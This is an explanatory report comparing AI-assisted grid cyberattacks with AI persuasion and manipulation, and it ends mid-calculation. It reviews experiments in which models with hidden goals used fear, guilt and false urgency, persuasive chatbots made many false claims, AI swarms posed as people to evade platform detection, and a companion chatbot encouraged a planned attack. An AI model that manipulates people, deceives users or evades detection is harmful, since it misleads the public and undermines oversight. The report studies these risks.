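Several sceptics expect recovery to limit the harm even when prevention fails. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought attacks by AI agents would be big and hard to stop completely, but probably recoverable if people prepared for them. The British plant was out of service for four days, which makes this harder to judge. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Help Net Security that four days could count as quick, depending on the scale of the attack. Losing one small plant for that long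 does little harm, but losing dozens of large ones could cause a blackout about as long as the one in GovAI's scenario.

John Halstead, a researcher at GovAI, noted in the Transformer article (about September 2025) that very large cyberattacks have usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the costliest ever may be NotPetya, at $10 billion. That record is a good reason to doubt that a $100 billion attack is likely in any given year, but it is a weaker guide to what AI will change, because nearly all those attacks happened before AI could do much hacking. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said in the same article that nobody has the data to measure a risk from technology this new.

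Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told Transformer that early attempts to have AI break into a network on its own had produced results that "aren't great". AISI's later tests have made that judgement out of date, at least for undefended networks. His argument that defenders should gain more from AI than attackers over many years has held up better. Both can use AI to find flaws, but defenders fix the ones they find.

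Grid equipment may be slow to benefit from this. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that operators find industrial systems difficult to patch and cannot simply switch them off. Attackers can use a new flaw as soon as AI finds it, while a power company may have to wait months for planned maintenance to patch it. The danger from AI could grow for some years before better defences reduce it, even with programmes such as the US Energy Department's five-year Project Armor (MeriTalk, *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid*).

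### Forecasts of a major attack

Some forecasts are far more alarming than GovAI's analysis. The security company Centrii estimates a 92% chance of a major cyberattack on battery storage systems within five years, according to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026). Centrii expects such an attack to cause cascading blackouts and billions of dollars in damage in the United States and Britain.

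If the risk were the same every year, a 92% chance over five years would mean about 40% a year. At that rate, the chance of going ten years without such an attack would be less than 1%, yet none is known to have happened since the first Ukrainian blackout in 2015. A forecast this far above the historical rate needs strong evidence that the rate has changed. Centrii could argue that the danger is new, because companies have installed more batteries and attackers have better tools, but it has a commercial interest in saying so.

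The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. A $100 billion grid attack that relied on AI would count, but so would many smaller and more likely events. The panel's probability for such an attack should therefore be no higher than 62%, and it could be far lower.

The Center for AI Safety argues that AI able to carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure without human help could be a new "superweapon", with harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and might be easier to obtain. A week-long blackout would kill thousands of people at the death rates in recent blackouts, which makes that comparison hard to support. A blackout lasting months could kill far more, but to cause one, attackers would have to destroy large transformers in many regions faster than utilities could find or build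 replacements. No cyberattack is known to have destroyed a large transformer.

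## How strongly can AI change what people believe and do?

AI could cause harm by influencing people, for example by persuading millions to refuse a vaccine or support a war. Persuasion means changing beliefs or behaviour through communication, and manipulation means doing so by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Politicians, advertisers and propagandists used both long before AI, so the risk AI adds depends partly on how much more it can change what someone believes or does than a human persuader can. Since 2024, researchers have measured AI's persuasive effects in experiments with more than 100,000 participants.

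### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a conversation with an AI that argues for the statement or to a control group, which might chat about an unrelated topic. Everyone rates the statement again at the end. If the group that talked with this AI averages 62 and the control group 52, the effect is 10 points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance differences, so the conversation is the most likely reason for the gap.

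An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Points also don't translate directly into votes, since someone who moves from 30 to 40 still disagrees with the statement.

The size of an effect also depends on what the control group does. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave their control group one-sided arguments on cards. Their results therefore show only how much more effect an AI conversation had than the cards. Experiments that compare AI with no persuasion at all tend to produce larger effects.

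According to *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, asking people whether they like a message is a weaker test of persuasion than measuring whether their attitudes change, because people can approve of a message without changing their minds. Some researchers instead record whether people sign a petition or donate money, and some survey them again months later to see whether any change lasted.

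### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people 41% and 52% further than a 200-word message written by the same model. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

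Opinions about candidates in a presidential election appear harder to shift. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which voters in the United States, Canada and Poland were randomly assigned to talk with an AI that favoured one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, held before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 people chatted with the AI for about six minutes (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Their preferences shifted by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The effect was stronger among the candidate's opponents and when the conversation was about policy. Few people changed how they planned to vote.

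David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Scientific American that a couple of points is not a huge effect but is more than advertisements achieve. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that one group moved by 3.9 points, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, which implies that the advertisements averaged about one point.

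### AI against expert humans

Earlier AI systems had no clear advantage over people. A 2023 review by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments with about 54,000 participants and found AI and human persuaders roughly equal, according to a summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

Newer systems do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group of persuaders came from a tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to be the most persuasive.

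| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two further four-hour sessions | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to argue with facts | 13 to 14 |

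During the coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. In the main analysis, none of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Of the participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

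AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied with about 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't separate their effects. They also disabled copying and pasting to stop anyone using AI-written text, so a real campaigner who could paste prepared answers might do better than these debaters did.

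AI moved people 13 or 14 points, about 4 to 6 points more than experts did, so a skilled person could have had most of the same effect. But skilled persuaders are scarce, and in a single conversation AI moved people nearly three times as far as an ordinary person did.

### What makes an AI persuasive

Larger models are more persuasive, but further training can matter more than size. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models trained with ten times more computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them further in different ways.

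The researchers also trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation could run a model of that size without a frontier company's permission or safeguards. Strong persuasion therefore does not require advanced AI, although advanced AI may be better at it.

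Personalisation has added little to AI's persuasiveness. When the *Science* experiments gave models information such as a person's age, politics and reasons for an opinion, the average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for tailored messages from GPT-4. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result for both tailored and interactive messages. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive. An AI with access to years of someone's private messages would also know far more about that person than the models in the political experiments knew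 about participants.

The number of factual claims predicts persuasion much better. In the *Science* experiments, AI told to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to reframe an issue in moral terms, or to draw out the person's own experiences, did worse than that basic instruction. In the contest with experts, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between groups in that contest. That figure comes from 13 group averages, so it doesn't show that each claim persuades. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person.

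Models were less accurate when they made many claims. About 81% of the claims in the *Science* experiments were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. In the most persuasive conditions, AI made 22 claims per conversation and about 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

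False claims seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than a reason AI persuades people. As Rand told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying makes AI more persuasive.

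Listeners are poor at detecting the false claims. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people thought the persuader had lied. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes that an AI can also mislead with true claims if it leaves out the facts on the other side. Errors may also favour one side. In the American election experiment, the model that argued for Donald Trump was less accurate than the one that argued for Kamala Harris, according to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*. Nature Asia (2025) reports a warning from Vargiu and Nai that such imbalances can persist even when a model is instructed to be truthful.

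### Getting people to act

Persuasion matters more when it leads people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign petitions, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

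The methods that changed opinions most were not the best at producing signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, less than any of the seven other strategies the team tried. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The team found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but the two comparisons covered only 15 and 8 conditions, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

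The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but the increase in signing came mainly from existing supporters. An AI could therefore increase political action without changing many minds, by prompting sympathisers to act. Studies that measure only opinions would miss this effect.

AI has also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the last of the experiments with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 fundraisers came from a company that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. More people donated after talking with AI, and those who donated gave more. However, the fundraisers had to work by text, without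 the voice and physical presence that help them on a doorstep.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change fades within a month. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained by then. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained, according to Vargiu and Nai.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the contest with experts, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero, and AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

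These results suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If it lost 60% of its remaining strength every month, about 1% would be left after five months, but about 14% of AI's effect lasted at least that long. The comparison is rough because the one-month figure comes from different people and an older model. A small part of the change still seems to last, and even a short-lived effect could influence a vote or a financial decision made the same day.

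### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

None of the political experiments so far separates manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate the two in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They distinguish how often a model tries to manipulate people (its propensity) from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy).

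Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third of them read the one-sided cards, and the rest talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In half of the conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. In the other half, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

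In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked it to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they had not. The difference in success at persuading people was much smaller. The table shows the share of people who switched sides among those who began with the opposite view.

| Subject | Cards | AI without instructions to manipulate | AI told to manipulate |
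|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

AI clearly beat the cards on policy and investment. The instruction to manipulate significantly affected how many people switched on health, but not on the other two topics. Google's safety training may have made the model cautious about health, and participants found it repetitive and less helpful on that topic. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, which made AI look weaker by comparison.

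The number of manipulative replies a model gives is a poor predictor of how many people it will sway, because one-sided argument can persuade many people without much manipulation, and even frequent manipulation may add little. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and blaming an outside group with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

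The counts are uncertain because another AI model made them. That model agreed with expert judgements on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones.

AI had less influence on actions than on beliefs. On policy, the share of people willing to sign a petition rose from 34% with the cards to about 40% with AI, but donations did not rise significantly. In the investment task, AI increased the share who risked their own bonus from 52% to about 61%. Results differed between countries, most between India and the two Western countries, so a test in one place may not predict effects elsewhere.

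### What the experiments cannot show

Researchers paid the participants for their attention. In the contest with experts, half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more, and few people would give a stranger's political messages that much time without payment. All of these experiments therefore overstate AI's effect on someone who closes the window after one line. But participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more wary than people who meet a disguised chatbot.

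Almost all participants heard only one side. In an election or a public health crisis, people also hear from opponents, friends and journalists, and they may talk with another AI that argues the other side. Subtracting a control group's score doesn't correct for this, because the control group heard no one argue back either.

Participants also risked little, at most a few pounds or an email address. The results don't show that a conversation could make someone give up a job, refuse medical treatment or commit violence. Ethics rules stop researchers from testing this directly, and a 10-point change on a scale can't be used to estimate how many people would take such steps.

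Experiments of this size are also poor at detecting rare reactions. If a conversation led one person in 10,000 to do something dangerous, a study with 10,000 participants would have a 37% chance of including no such person. One or two cases would barely affect the average, but at the same rate, 10,000 out of 100 million users would do something dangerous.

The experiments also measure brief conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, while some people talk with the same chatbot every day and come to trust it. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that researchers should examine. Trials of a single conversation don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each conversation left a lasting change of 1.9 points and the changes added up, ten conversations would move someone by 19 points. If later conversations mostly repeated the first, the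 total might stay close to 1.9.

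## What stands between persuasive AI and a mass catastrophe?

In experiments, researchers pay attentive people to talk with a chatbot. Outside experiments, someone has to get people to start the conversation and stay in it, and other messages may undo the chatbot's effect. Enough of those who change their minds must then do something harmful to pass a catastrophic threshold.

A campaign may have to persuade a very large number of people to cause a mass catastrophe. Suppose a vaccine lowers each person's chance of dying in a pandemic by half a percentage point. Persuading a million people to refuse it would cause about 5,000 deaths, which is severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Causing a million deaths would require persuading 200 million people. Swinging an election doesn't pass any threshold for deaths by itself, but it could if the winner started a war. An election that led to permanent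 authoritarian rule could also qualify, since Saeri and colleagues treat such rule as equivalent to a million deaths.

### Finding people who will listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured both how well a chatbot persuades and how hard it is to find listeners. In one survey experiment, either a chatbot or a three-minute video of a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and a month later, support was still about 5 points higher. A second experiment, with a newer model and real campaign advertisements, also found no advantage for the chatbot.

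The researchers then advertised the chatbot on Meta's social networks and offered people $1 to talk with it. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (just under 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. This estimate assumes that the conversations were as persuasive as those in the survey and that a change of opinion on one policy meant a vote.

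Chen and colleagues estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per vote for the chatbot and $100 for video advertisements. However, they assumed that the videos would have only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, and they did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. They chose 1% because it was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the videos' cost to about $7 per vote. The study therefore doesn't show that chatbots are a cheaper way to win votes. It used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models persuade better, but that doesn't make more people click on an advertisement.

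### When 6,000 votes matter

Suppose a campaign targets 10 million voters with a chatbot. If 5% of them hold a conversation, 3 in 100 of those change their vote, and 40% of the changes last until election day, the campaign gains

10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 6,000 votes

If all 6,000 switch from one candidate to the other, the margin between the two changes by 12,000. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by winning Florida by 537 votes. Joe Biden won Arizona by about 10,500 votes in 2020. At the same rates, a campaign that targeted all of Arizona's roughly 3.4 million voters would have gained about 2,000 votes, too few to change the result. To swing an election this way, a campaign needs a very close race with many voters, and it has to know in advance where that race will be.

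| Change to the example | Lasting votes |
|---|---|
| None | 6,000 |
| The AI persuades one and a half times as many people | 9,000 |
| Every change lasts until election day | 15,000 |
| Only 0.9% hold a conversation, as in the Meta test | about 1,100 |
| Half of the targeted voters hold a conversation | 60,000 |

Doubling any one of the three rates doubles the result, but the share of people who hold a conversation varies most in practice. AI moved opinions roughly one and a half times as far as elite debaters did. But popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, according to the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. The actor best placed to influence an election with AI may therefore be a company whose chatbot millions of voters already use.

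### Prior beliefs and rival messages

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that AI has less influence on elections than people think, because mass persuasion is hard with any tool. It cites a review of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

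Voters judge new claims by their existing loyalties. Simon and Altay report that when people repeatedly saw false statements Donald Trump had made, Republicans came to believe them more and Democrats less. Most people also get their news from a few sources they trust, which makes it hard for an unknown account to influence them even if its posts are well written.

Advertisements can't answer a doubter's objections, so their effects may understate how persuasive a chatbot can be. AI conversations moved people about 50% more than AI-written messages did, but an effect 50% larger than a typical advertisement's would still be small.

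Opponents can use AI too. If two campaigns reach the same number of voters with equally persuasive chatbots, their gains roughly cancel out. This protection fails if only one side has a strong model, or if a government silences the other side.

Warning people before they talk to an AI may also reduce its influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with about 3,200 Americans in total, in which such a warning cut the AI's effect by about 46%. If it cut the share of people who changed their vote by the same proportion, the 6,000 votes would fall to about 3,200. However, a propagandist who disguises a chatbot as a person won't give the warning, so someone else would have to.

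Even a successful conversation may not lead to action, especially when the action is riskier than signing a petition. After their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all.

### What researchers found in recent elections

AI-generated content made up a small part of the misleading material that researchers found in the elections of 2024. Simon and Altay collect several counts:

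- In India, about 1% of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content.
- The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined.
- On Meta's platforms, AI produced less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined around elections worldwide.

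These counts are better evidence about fake pictures and recordings than about persuasion, because researchers can't easily recognise AI-written text and can't see private conversations with chatbots. A few well-timed fakes could also matter. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording of a candidate apparently discussing electoral fraud went viral, and his party lost. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, and the winning side had other sources of support. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones.

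Someone can also use a false message to try to keep people from voting without changing their opinions. In 2024, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

Covert influence operations have also struggled to find an audience. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, and that researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models and said none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. In September 2024, US intelligence agencies said AI was improving and speeding up foreign operations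 but had not revolutionised them. Investigators can only study the operations they discover, so the record may leave out the most successful ones.

Romania is a more worrying case. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, which a little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, had won. Intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign on TikTok to promote him. The campaign did not need frontier AI, and it isn't clear how many votes it gained him, but TikTok's recommendations could supply the reach that a new chatbot lacks.

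Many more people now use chatbots than in 2024. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, interviewed Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, whose team had tested the major chatbots before the vote. The researchers posed as believers in election conspiracy theories, and every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. But half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and the chatbots were poor at recognising AI-generated images, including their own.

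In the same tests, the chatbot Grok wrote a hundred prompts for fake images and documents about election fraud, and every AI tool the team tried produced some deceptive material from them. AI makes false evidence easier to produce, but forgers still have to get people to see and believe it.

### Swarms that imitate public agreement

A swarm is a group of AI agents that pose as different people and coordinate their activity. Schroeder and colleagues describe how one operator could run thousands of these fake personas, which would join online communities, vary their style to avoid detection, and stay for months. The swarm could also test many versions of a message and keep those that got the best response.

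Such a swarm could influence people without winning an argument. Ten neighbours separately reporting a smell of gas is stronger evidence than one report. If one person controls all ten accounts, the other nine reports add nothing, but readers may not know that. A swarm could make a fringe demand look popular, or drive officials and journalists out of public life with abuse that looks spontaneous. In the worst case that Schroeder and colleagues consider, a coordinated campaign to cast doubt on courts and electoral commissions makes people willing to accept a postponed election or emergency rule.

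One argument is that reliance on human labour, blunt messages and slow revision limited Russia's 2016 influence operation, and that AI removes these limits. AI clearly reduces the labour, but ten times as many posts won't reach ten times as many people if nobody follows the accounts. A swarm of AI-run accounts could partly overcome this by liking and sharing its own posts, so that a platform's software recommends them to real users.

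Platforms often find fake accounts by looking for suspiciously similar behaviour, so a swarm of AI accounts that behave differently from one another could avoid detection. Schroeder and colleagues propose detectors that run continuously, simulated swarms to test those detectors before elections, and software that warns users about suspicious posts. Their paper is a policy proposal and doesn't measure how far a swarm can change opinions. Access to a real audience is probably the limiting factor, so platforms may be able to prevent more harm than AI developers can by making their models less persuasive.

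### Incitement to mass violence

Propaganda has contributed to mass killing without AI. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, while the radio station RTLM urged listeners to take part. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good reception to those with poor reception, and estimated in 2014 that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of the violence.

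If he is right, most of the killing would have happened without the station. An army and militias had weapons, local officials organised searches and roadblocks, and foreign governments did not intervene in time. But a tenth of the violence could still mean about 50,000 deaths. Propaganda can therefore add a catastrophic number of deaths even where other factors are the main limit.

Myanmar's army committed most of the violence that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2017. United Nations investigators found that hatred spread on Facebook beforehand had contributed to it. In India in 2018, by contrast, WhatsApp rumours about child kidnappers led mobs to kill about two dozen people in separate attacks. Those mobs needed little organisation, but each attack was small.

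AI could write incitement in every local language and fabricate convincing footage of atrocities by the other side. That could help an armed movement recruit people faster or attack more places at once. But the limiting factor for killing on the scale of the Rwandan genocide is organised force that nobody restrains, because AI propaganda doesn't supply a militia or stop the police from intervening.

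### Radicalising a few people

A single violent person can pass the lowest casualty thresholds without AI. In Norway in 2011, Anders Breivik killed 77 people with a bomb and guns. Personal encouragement from an AI could increase the number of people who attempt such attacks.

In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a companion chatbot about his plan, and its replies had encouraged him. He was also mentally ill, so the case doesn't show that the chatbot caused the attempt.

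Suppose 500 million people use chatbots and one in a million of them, or 500 people, begins to plan an attack as a result. If 2% of those 500 carry out an attack, and one attack in ten kills more than 50 people, there would be one attack that kills more than 50.

Attacks that kill at least 50 people are often limited by people's willingness to carry them out, and persuasive AI could plausibly make more people willing. To kill a million people, a lone attacker would also need a far more powerful weapon. AI could also make people less willing to attack, since Simon and Altay cite experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

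### Deceiving a leader in a crisis

Reach matters much less when the target is one person with authority over an army. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a hoax caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and the hoax required no AI.

AI makes it much easier to imitate a person's voice convincingly. In 2025 somebody used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, but American officials said the attempts failed. An officer who receives a strange order can call back on a known line or ask a colleague to confirm it. Those checks are less reliable when leaders believe they have only minutes, already expect an attack, and cannot reach the other side.

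The risk is AI-assisted, but it is usually limited by whether somebody checks the message before acting on it. Better fakes weaken checks that rely on recognising a face or voice, but they are much less effective against checks made by calling a known number. A forger without AI could still succeed if nobody makes that call.

### One adviser for hundreds of millions

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that AI persuasion could become dangerous through long relationships. She accepted much of the sceptics' case, agreeing that evidence for the power of advertising was mixed and that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers. But she thought friends and partners probably influence people more, and that AI companions and assistants could supply the personal time this takes, which nobody had been able to mass-produce before.

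Barnes called an AI's persuasion moderately competent if, after some months of free use, a person would have an even chance of forming an emotional bond with the AI that affected their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Whoever controlled the AI could choose those opinions. In her worst case, ideological movements that spread aggressively would use such systems to keep their followers and teach their children, which could lead to stable authoritarian rule or to groups that can no longer cooperate.

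Simon and Altay answer that even romantic partners don't change each other's politics much. Couples tend to agree because people choose partners with similar views, and there is little evidence that partners persuade each other. Users also know that an AI companion is artificial, and strong attachments to one still appear to be unusual. An AI built to please its user may adopt that user's views rather than change them.

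Barnes could reply that people choose an assistant because it is useful, so its politics may differ from theirs at the start, whereas partners usually begin with similar politics. An AI that reinforces what its users already believe could also produce the entrenched groups she fears without converting anyone. A company could also reach far more people than a partner does, by adjusting the answers of an assistant that hundreds of millions consult every day.

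Simon and Altay concede that they can't rule out a company manipulating its own users. They expect regulation and public anger to restrain such a company, and think people would notice all but the subtlest attempts. Their argument is more convincing in a country with a free press and several competing assistants than in one where the government chooses the assistant and controls the news.

An AI adviser with no political aim could also do harm. If 300 million people rely on one system, 10% ask it what to do in an emergency, and 1% of those follow the same dangerous advice, 300,000 people are at risk at once. Several independent advisers would be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

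Personal advice on this scale requires AI, because no government or company could employ enough human advisers. The worst political outcome doesn't depend on AI in the same way, since dictators have long controlled what people read and hear without it. AI could make a dictatorship permanent only if one group also had lasting control of the main assistant and the power to shut out its rivals.

Barnes and the sceptics disagree mainly about whether months of trust make an AI much more influential than one conversation does. The short experiments can't settle this, and subtle steering would be hard to measure even in a longer trial. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 14,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift. They would also need a comparison group that did not use the assistant,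 which would be hard to find if nearly everyone relied on it.

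## Which is worse, mass manipulation or the loss of power and communications?

Researchers can estimate a blackout's deaths and costs within months, but they may need decades to work out a propaganda campaign's effects. Comparisons based on early figures therefore tend to make infrastructure failure look worse. In the table, mass manipulation includes propaganda spread without AI, because nearly all the historical evidence is about that kind.

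| Measure | Loss of power and communications | Mass manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on record | About 700 in Texas in 2021 | Perhaps 50,000 from radio propaganda in Rwanda in 1994; no mass deaths traced to AI persuasion |
| Losses on record | $80 billion to $130 billion in Texas, including storm damage | No reliable total |
| Plausible worst case | Thousands of deaths in a week-long blackout for 100 million people, and far more if many large transformers burn out | War, mass killing or lasting authoritarian rule |
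| Speed | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for one person's opinion, months or years for a political system |
| Duration | Usually hours or days | Mostly months for an opinion, possibly decades for a regime |
| Reversibility | Crews usually restore service | People can change their minds, but a government can block correction |
| Ease of detection | Immediate | Hard, especially for small shifts |
| Limiting factor | For a very large attack, coordination across many sites | Access to an audience; for mass killing, armed force that nobody restrains |
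| Dependence on AI | Low for accidents and storms, possibly higher for a very large cyberattack | Low for propaganda, high for personal advice to hundreds of millions of people |

### Why the ranking changes with the measure

Rwanda has the highest death toll in the table, so infrastructure failure isn't the deadlier of the two by every count. But the Rwandan estimate wasn't published until twenty years after the genocide, and blackout deaths are easier to attribute. Losing communications alone has killed far fewer people than losing power, though failed emergency calls may have contributed to several deaths.

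Power and communications failures have clearly caused larger recorded financial losses than manipulation. Losses from manipulation can be counted when it takes the form of fraud, but nobody has a credible figure for what it costs a country to elect a government on false claims.

The worst cases are harder to rank. A week-long blackout for 100 million people would probably kill thousands, while Saeri and colleagues treat permanent authoritarian rule as equivalent to a million deaths. But manipulation alone can't establish such rule, because the new rulers would also need police and soldiers who obey them.

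A grid can fail in seconds and usually recovers within days. Political damage builds more slowly but can last longer, because a government elected on a false claim may stay in office for years after voters learn the truth.

A blackout is obvious, but even a large trial might not detect that a company had shifted its users' opinions by one point. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm from everyday use of AI gets less attention because there is no single event for people to picture. The paper presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence. It gives researchers a reason to look for slow harm, but it doesn't show that they would find any.

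A rough calculation shows how much the ranking depends on values. Suppose manipulation raises the chance of a ten-year dictatorship in a country of 50 million people by one percentage point. That adds

50,000,000 × 3,650 × 0.01 = about 1.8 billion

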